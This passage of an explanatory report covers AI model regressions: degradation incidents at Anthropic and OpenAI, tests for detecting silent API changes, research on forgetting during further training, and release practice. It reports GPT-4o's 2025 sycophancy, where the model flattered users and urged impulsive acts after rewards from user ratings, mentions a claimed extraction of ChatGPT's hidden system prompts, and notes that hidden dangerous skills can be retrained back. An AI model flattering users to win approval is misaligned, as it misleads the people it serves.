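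The last change was a length limit, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt when it released Opus 4.7 on April 16 because the model tends to write long answers. The limit was 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

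A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance. A similar drop in two versions makes that less likely, though Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its margin of error. A user who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on release day received new weights and a harmful instruction together, and could easily have blamed the new model for a decline caused by the instruction. Running the older model with the same instruction separates the instruction's effect from that of the new weights.

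The three changes began at different times and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. None of them was in effect between April 10 and April 16, so they can't explain complaints about answers from that week.

After this investigation, Anthropic introduced new rules for changes to the product. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It restricts instructions written for one model to that model. More of its staff are to use the same build as customers, instead of the version for testing new features. Any change that might reduce intelligence gets a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. These rules would probably have caught the length limit. The memory bug is harder to guard against, because more evaluations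 help only if one of them includes a session left idle.

### User complaints as evidence

In both cases, users noticed something wrong before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the 2026 faults. But users also complain after launches that have no known fault. Simon Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He thought the 2025 case was notable because Anthropic confirmed that some Opus 4.1 responses were lower in quality during a 56.5-hour period.

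OpenAI faced similar complaints within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题* (2026), the head of product for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, announced on September 12 that his team had worked with users and fixed three problems:

- Some skills written for earlier models activated too often or kept Astra from checking its own work. (A skill is a saved set of instructions that a model loads for a particular kind of task.)
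- An optional experiment in memory handling could make the model stop early or reply to an old message. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some wrongly configured servers measurably lowered the quality of the small part of the traffic that passed through them.

These correspond to three different rows of the table of sources: the user's own prompts, memory handling and serving. The people who complained were right that something was wrong, but saying only that Astra had become less intelligent would not have helped anyone find any of the three causes.

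Three days later, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that a new version of ChatGPT and Codex had eased some of the problems but not eliminated them. It also reported claims that Chinese-language users had suffered most and that many were being routed to weaker models. The fixes that OpenAI listed on September 12 don't confirm the claim about routing, since a wrongly configured server is not the same as a weaker model. The article adds that such complaints appear a few days after every major launch. It suggests that a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits may be the cause, but offers no evidence for either.

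Suppose that one launch in five has a serious fault, and that complaints of a general decline follow every faulty launch and 95% of sound ones. Such complaints raise the chance of a fault only from 20% to 21%. Reports of a specific symptom can be far more useful. If foreign characters appear in English answers after 30% of faulty launches but only 1% of sound ones, reports of them raise the chance to 88%. Developers therefore learn more from the content, timing and distribution of complaints than from their number. Reports that share a platform, a product version or a resumed session are particularly useful.

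Some complaints are accurate but aren't about a decline. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) called Astra an incredibly impressive model, but compared AI engineering to a system that demands ever more effort without improving output. Repairing a server wouldn't address that objection. Other complaints may come from outdated prompts. In its guide *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tells developers to revisit their skill descriptions, standing instructions and task prompts to keep unnecessary text out of the model's context. According to a post archived by the newsletter The Code, very detailed instructions can now hinder results where they used to help. Instructions that help the smaller models Sol and Luna may constrain Astra too much, which makes it awkward for a team to share one set of instructions across different models.

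Complaints can also outlast the faults that started them. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes a complaint that Opus 4.7 had become worse "in an almost unexplainable way", posted on May 12, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic withdrew the length limit. Anthropic's status page recorded higher error rates for the model on four days that month, which may have added to the impression. Users who had heard about the April faults may also have been quicker to see ordinary mistakes as a decline, or another fault may have remained. Rerunning a saved test could settle the question in a way that one post can't.

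### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Customers can't inspect the weights behind an API, but they can check whether its answers still come from the same distribution. A single different answer may be random variation, but over many answers each model has its own pattern of likely and unlikely wordings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test that compares these patterns using only the text of the answers.

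The tester sends the same prompts to two sources, such as an API today and the same API last month, and collects several answers to each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the sources is:

distance = average matches within source 1 + average matches within source 2 − 2 × average matches between them

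If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two answers of 50 tokens match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same source, but at 9 when they come from different sources. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. A permutation test shuffles the answers between the two sources many times to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

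With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the model and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. The test could also detect fine-tuning on programming examples from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, so training on one narrow subject changed the model's output on others.

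Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints, each one model as offered by one provider, with the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's weights did. The answers from one provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The results are weak evidence of what these providers serve now, but they showed that a model's name alone doesn't guarantee its behavior.

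The test is expensive for a customer to repeat every hour. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for APIs that report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the chips process each request together with other people's, so they average ten replies from each period and use shuffling to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

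| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so the low score for Gao and colleagues' test doesn't mean it misses large changes. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities.

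*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes this requirement by searching for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can shift those odds enough to be detected from its output alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only methods. *You've Changed* (2025) describes another text-based test, which is relevant to suspicions about routing because it can also detect a shift in the proportions when an API mixes answers from several models. A web page that 凤凰网 recommended to Astra users applies a cruder form of the same idea, identifying GPT models by the numbers they produce when asked for random ones. The page doesn't work for other companies' models, and 凤凰网's article gives no error rate.

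A positive result from any of these tests shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. New chips can alter the probabilities without making the answers worse. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap on programming problems. A customer who detects a change should therefore rerun an item-by-item test before calling the change a regression.

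A test that finds no difference is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers that differed statistically from the official models' on both mathematics and science questions. But the paper warns that passing the test would not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Rare faults, such as the misrouting of 0.8% of requests in August 2025, are also easy to miss. The faults of April 2026 were all in the product, so no test of the API could have detected them.

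All these methods need a reference sample, which nobody outside the company can create for a closed model after it has changed. Customers who depend on a model should therefore save its answers to a fixed set of prompts while it is working well. *You've Changed* proposes that developers share the work through community-run observatories, which would collect such samples regularly and make them available to anyone who suspects a change.

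## Why further training erases skills and how to limit the loss

If a newer version scores lower on a saved test and adapting the prompts doesn't help, the cause is probably in the weights. Developers often make a new version by training an old one further, and this can damage the old one's skills. Research on this effect, called forgetting, goes back to at least 1989. Developers can reduce forgetting in several ways, but each has a drawback, such as extra computation, a need for old data or slower learning.

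### How new data overwrites old skills

Many of a neural network's skills depend on the same weights. Each training step changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples, regardless of the effect on anything else.

A toy model with two weights shows how this causes forgetting. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and training sets both weights to 1. In the new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3.

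1. On the new input, the model gives 1, which is too low.
2. Training raises w₁. It leaves w₂ alone because x₂ is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the output.
3. Training ends when w₁ reaches 3 and the new answer is correct.
4. On the old input, the model now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The loss was avoidable, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks. Training on both examples would find these weights, but training on the new one alone never changes w₂. A large model has billions of weights and far more ways to solve both tasks, but training on new data alone may still not find any of them.

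A model can also stop using a skill that is still intact. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a model that produces an old behavior with probability β and a new one with probability 1 − β. If it already does both perfectly, and the two never lead to the same output, its error on the new data is:

error = ln(1 / (1 − β))

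This is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero only when β is zero. Training on new data alone therefore keeps lowering β until the old behavior disappears, even though the part of the model that produces it hasn't changed. In a real model, the prompt also affects which behavior appears, so a different prompt may bring the old one back.

### Skills that are hidden, not erased

Researchers can check whether a skill is gone by briefly retraining the model on some of the old material and testing it on the rest. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on a model that had learned one task and then another. At each stage, the researchers retrained a copy on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost its knowledge of the second half, retraining on the first half could not have restored it. Recovery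 stayed near 100% for the first 150 steps of training on the new task and was still 96% at the end.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a test without this step can't distinguish a hidden skill from an erased one. Harmon and colleagues found several hidden skills when they read models' answers. A model trained on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue with a program, which made the answer hard to extract. Another model gave a number where the test required a letter. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the code models seemed to have forgotten much less.

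A developer can restore a hidden skill with much less training than an erased one. A lower score on a dangerous-capability test after further training is therefore weak evidence that the danger has gone. The skill may only be hidden, and someone with access to the weights might bring it back with a short round of training.

### Successors that never had the skill

A version pre-trained from scratch can't forget its predecessor's skills, because it never had them. It may fail on old items because its training data or design is different, or by chance, as happened with the two image classifiers in the first section.

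Outsiders often don't know whether a developer trained a new version from the old one's weights, so they shouldn't assume that a regression is forgetting. The available remedies also depend on this. If the two models never shared a starting point, the developer can't keep the new weights close to the old ones, but can still include the old training data or train the new model to imitate the old one's answers.

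### How much real models forget

The broadest measurements come from Harmon and colleagues, who in October 2025 compared models before and after further training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into nearly 100 subjects, sorted those into nine groups, and corrected the results for lucky guesses.

| Further training | Examples | Forgetting | New correct answers |
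|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on one field | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | low to moderate, worse for mathematics models | few |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | moderate, most in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | many in mathematics and logic |
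| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | low | few |
| The same, with much more data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | mixed, and high after narrow training on code | mixed |

This is less forgetting than many earlier studies found. Those studies often trained a model on a series of separate tasks, whereas the developers of these models generally used broader mixtures of data. Forgetting peaked in culture, but that group contained only two tests, one on sports and one on recommending movies, so the peak doesn't show that the models forgot customs or history.

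Larger models usually forgot less, though Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting increased with size among models with one to seven billion parameters. When reasoning training used a lot of data, no single factor, including size, explained the results.

They also tried model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training:

merged weights = α × weights before + (1 − α) × weights after

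In the toy model, averaging the two sets of weights equally gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model then outputs 3 on the old task and 2 on the new one, and both are wrong. Merging also caused problems in real models. Mixing even a little of the original model into Qwen2.5-Coder or OpenThinker3 made each worse, and the merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still had moderate forgetting. The researchers merged only two models at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more, so merging may work better in other conditions.

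### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which usually come from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Because they trained dozens of models with different settings, they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Among these, reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

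Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers. Reinforcement learning favors correct answers that the model already gives fairly often, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the examples, even if it had an equally good answer of its own. They measure how far a model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p(y) is the probability of answer y:

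KL = Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

This invented example has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong one. The examples for supervised fine-tuning all use B.

| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the old one. In a small image network, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. When the image network was fine-tuned on labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so forgetting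 depended on how close the model stayed to the old one rather than on the training method.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. This table shows the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small gain.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
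|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The two studies agree that the advantage comes from training on the model's own current answers, but they disagree about how well the KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation. In one case, supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen model on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while fine-tuning it on another model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9. Combining different tasks probably lowered the correlation, since the divergence was much higher on arithmetic whatever the method. Reinforcement learning still had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in all six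 comparisons for which Chen and colleagues published both.

### What the 2026 studies add

Some later results are also evidence against KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation was based on only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

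Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, despite a larger divergence. The original model answered chemistry questions using 297 attention heads, components that pass information between different parts of a text. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68% of these heads and supervised fine-tuning 52%. Chemistry was part of the new task, so this is only indirect evidence about older skills. The two methods also had different starting points, because they ran reinforcement learning on a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

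Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that researchers should measure the divergence on the old tasks, because that is where the loss occurs. They prove an upper limit on the loss:

loss ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

B is the difference between the best and worst possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. With scores of 0 or 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, the loss can't exceed 10 percentage points. For answers of up to 10,000 tokens, the limit rises to 100 points, so the formula no longer rules out any loss. A model may also diverge a lot without losing anything, for example by rewording its correct answers, so the result of Rojas Nunez and colleagues doesn't contradict this formula.

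Luo and colleagues also trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They used datasets from 2025 because a model may already have seen older ones in pre-training, which would make forgetting look milder. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-4B. GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning, and CPO is the researchers' remedy. The last column shows the average score on 11 other tests, which was 59.5% before training.

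| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Training with GRPO still caused a loss of 11 points on the five tasks, about half the loss from supervised fine-tuning. This fits a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model could already do.

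Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the training data never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to how GRPO works. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore stops reinforcing a question once the model has mastered it, and later updates can erode the skill. If the model can then no longer produce any correct answers, it can't regain the skill, because there is no success to reward.

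To test the role of this shifting focus, they saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For a Llama model trained on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

The amount of forgetting from supervised fine-tuning also varies, depending on how well the examples match the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on examples from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The smaller Qwen3 model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on a test of difficult science questions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that even correct examples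 can cause forgetting if the model being trained also has to copy their style.

Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both methods and reported the two together. But they compared published models that differed in size, data and starting point, so their results can't isolate the effect of the method. The controlled studies, which are better evidence on that question, suggest that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source, but doesn't prevent it, especially across several unfamiliar tasks. Most of these experiments used models with no more than eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

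### Ways to limit the loss

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost | Can it carry skills over to a successor trained afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | old examples or successful answers | storage and extra computation | yes |
| Penalty on changed outputs | the old model | slower learning | yes |
| Protection of important weights | the old weights | less freedom to learn | no |
| Training on the model's own answers | a way to check answers | time to generate them | no |
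| Weighted distillation | the old model's outputs on items with known answers | may copy some of the old model's habits | yes |
| Compatibility adapter | both versions and data for the task | a separate adapter for each task | yes |

**Replay** mixes old material into the new training data. In the toy model, this lets training find the weights that solve both tasks. Shen and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning by storing the model's successful answers and training on some of them again at each step, prioritizing questions the model rarely solved. This reduced forgetting in seven of eight experiments. The exception was a puzzle on which ordinary training had stalled early, leaving the model little skill to lose. Replay raised final accuracy on that puzzle from 31.8% to 58.6%.

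The largest model tested, Qwen3-8B, shows the trade-off on mathematics. Each question's highest success rate during training was compared with its final rate.

| Training | Gain at each question's best point | Loss since then | Net gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2 points | 17.5 points | 10.7 points | 34.4% |
| With replay | 22.1 points | 4.5 points | 17.6 points | 41.3% |

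The model learned less with replay but kept more of what it learned. Some of the measured loss may be noise, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Noise can't easily explain the higher final accuracy with replay. Replay is harder when a developer no longer has the old data or privacy rules forbid its use.

**A penalty on divergence** discourages the new model from answering differently from the old one. Developers often add such a penalty to reinforcement learning, but usually calculate it only on the new task. Chen and colleagues removed it and found little difference in most cases. Luo and colleagues found that it consistently slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. A penalty that ties a model to its original version can't protect skills it gained later. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, this kind of penalty worked well for programming, where the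 original model could already solve most problems given enough attempts. In mathematics, however, it allowed more forgetting than replay did.

**Protecting important weights** requires no old data. Luo and colleagues' CPO method assumes that the weights that changed most while the model was learning a task are the most important for it. After each task, it adds those weights to a protected list, and it penalizes changes to them during later training. Protecting these weights raised the final average to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of random weights left it at 56.2%, about the same as with no protection. CPO added negligible computation, and the model learned new tasks almost as well. Despite the higher average, the model's score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, still fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

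**Training on the model's own answers** brings some of the benefit of reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then trained it on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. Generating all the answers before training worked much less well, because the answers no longer matched the model once it had changed. The order of training matters too. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that doing supervised fine-tuning second can overwrite what reinforcement learning taught, because it changes the weights much more.

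**Weighted distillation** was an early remedy designed specifically for negative flips. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Yan and colleagues' 2020 version gives extra weight to the items that the old model got right:

total error = ordinary error + Σ (a + b × old model correct) × distance from the old model's output

"Old model correct" is 1 when the old model is correct and 0 otherwise, so a sets the basic pressure to imitate and b adds more where a negative flip is possible. If b were zero, the new model would be under as much pressure to copy the old model's mistakes as its correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related approach from 2021, in which Xie and colleagues first required the negative flip rate to stay below a fixed limit, then replaced this requirement with a distillation term that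 is easier to train with.

Two methods from 2024 brought these ideas to language models. MUSCLE trains a compatibility adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a new model behave more like the old one on a particular task. It reduced negative flips by at most 40%, on models that are now obsolete. FlipGuard is used during training on human preferences. When the model starts to do worse on an example than it did before this training, FlipGuard adds a penalty that pulls it back toward its earlier answer. FlipGuard's results are also dated, but both methods target the losses users notice, and do so more directly than a general penalty on change.

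### Losses that developers accept on purpose

A model can lose skills as a side effect of an improvement the developer wants. By 2022, researchers were using the term "alignment tax" for the skills a model loses when developers train it to follow instructions and human preferences. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found model merging to be the best of several ways to reduce this loss, but their own failures with merging suggest that the result doesn't apply to every kind of further training. Training for new skills can also weaken safety behavior, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the tasks they used to measure forgetting.

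A negative flip can also be intentional. If a new version refuses a dangerous request that the old one answered, a test of helpfulness may count the refusal as a loss even though the developer wanted it. The change becomes a problem when the new version also refuses harmless requests.

Zhang shows how a developer can set a limit on such a loss. The goal was for a small model that answers questions about images to decline unanswerable ones while keeping its correct answers to the others. A simple classifier uses the model's first output scores to estimate whether a question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang used separate data to choose a threshold that kept the share of correct answers lost on that data within a set limit. The final test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

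| Method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – |
| Threshold with a budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 |
| Threshold with a budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| Further training to decline | 87.5% | 140 |
| The classifier's default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |

Raising the budget from zero to 0.5% lost eight correct answers and gained about 610 correct refusals. Moving from there to the default threshold lost another 290 answers and gained about 915 more refusals, which is far fewer refusals gained per answer lost. The threshold method can't correct any of the model's wrong answers, whereas further training to decline also fixed 33 of them. A single budget counts every lost answer equally, so a developer who cares more about medical questions than movie trivia would need a separate, stricter budget for the medical ones.

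## Deciding whether to release, roll back or keep the older version

Better training reduces regressions but doesn't eliminate them, so a developer still has to decide whether a new version is good enough to replace the old one. Customers then make the same decision for their own work, usually with less information and sometimes with a deadline. Both decide better if they define failure before they see the results.

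### The order of the decision

A careful release has six steps:

1. List the skills and behaviors that may not decline, starting with those that would do the most harm if they failed.
2. Set a tolerance for each one before testing. This is a non-inferiority margin, with a separate value for each skill.
3. Test both versions, and stop if the new one misses any tolerance, even if its average has improved.
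4. Release the new version to a small share of users while the old version serves the rest.
5. Watch errors, complaints and a sample of results for a period fixed in advance.
6. Widen the release in stages, or switch everyone back to the old version.

A single limit on the average loss of skill can't replace separate limits for each skill, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, a hypothetical company that uses a model to summarize documents and make payments could be harmed more by an error in one task than in the other.

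| | Requests per day | Cost per error | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 9,000 | $1 | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
| Payments | 1,000 | $200 | 5 (0.5%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | | 455 (4.55%) | 285 (2.85%) |
| Cost of errors per day | | | $1,450 | $3,270 |

Average accuracy rises by 1.7 points, so the new version passes any tolerance for a drop in the average, but its errors cost more than twice as much as the older version's. The 180 better summaries save $180 a day, which is less than the cost of one wrong payment. A separate tolerance of 0.2 points for payments would have stopped the release. Weighting errors by cost would also have exposed the problem, but a version that made one more wrong payment a day would still pass if it produced 201 fewer bad summaries. A company that won't accept that trade needs a separate limit for payments.

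A small release is a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. If the new version handles 1% of the traffic for a week, it makes about 70 payments. On average, the old version would get 0.35 of them wrong and the new one 1.05, a difference too small to notice. At 10% of traffic for 30 days, the averages are 15 and 45 wrong payments. That difference is clear, but the extra errors cost the company about $6,000. It is cheaper to test thousands of payments before release and use the small release to look for problems that nobody thought to test for.

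### Criteria fixed in advance for medical AI

In the United States, makers of medical AI can commit to the first two steps in writing. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. A manufacturer can avoid this by including a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan has three parts:

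- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Suppose a program finds 92% of the fractures in a set of X-rays, and its plan requires every update to find at least as many without raising more false alarms. The manufacturer can't release an update under the plan if it finds 95% but raises more false alarms, even if most doctors would welcome the trade-off.

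The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance treats a failure to meet the criteria as a deviation from the plan. The agency says a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Selling the changed device without one can lead to legal action, including seizure. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but an authorized plan has legal force.

The law also prevents a series of small, permitted losses from lowering the baseline for later devices. Some manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

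This approach suits a device with one stated purpose, because its manufacturer can list most of the behaviors that matter. A general chatbot has too many uses for a complete list, so a serious regression may affect a behavior that nobody included.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such a regression in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

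The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
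|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets, such as mathematics, coding and personality | generally good | no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | didn't block it | they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off | sycophancy wasn't on their list, and some worried more about tone and style |
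| Trial with a small number of users | they seemed to like the new version | the measures lacked the detail to show sycophancy |

The metrics were good, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was also a weaker check than it looked, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had just become a training reward. A model trained to earn approval tends to get high ratings even when its advice is bad. A measure not used in training, such as whether the model points out the flaws in a bad business plan, would have been better evidence.

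OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new faults.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Keeping the update at 5% of users over that weekend would have exposed far fewer people to it. But it might also have delayed discovery of the problem, since the early measurements looked good and fewer people would have complained.

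Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behavior contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore taken the first step of a careful release by naming the behavior that mattered, but it had not decided how much sycophancy was acceptable and had no release test to measure it.

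Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback. He identified differences that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency fix, so the differences could be part of that fix rather than the cause.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release. This applies even if the evidence comes only from testers' impressions and the user trial looks good.
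- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates get an extra trial with volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

Giving more weight to testers' impressions can delay releases unnecessarily, because someone will probably feel uneasy about almost any release. A developer can't stop a release for every vague doubt, but it can delay long enough to test whether the doubt is justified. In this case, a few dozen conversations in which the user proposes something unwise might have been enough to compare the two versions.

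### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

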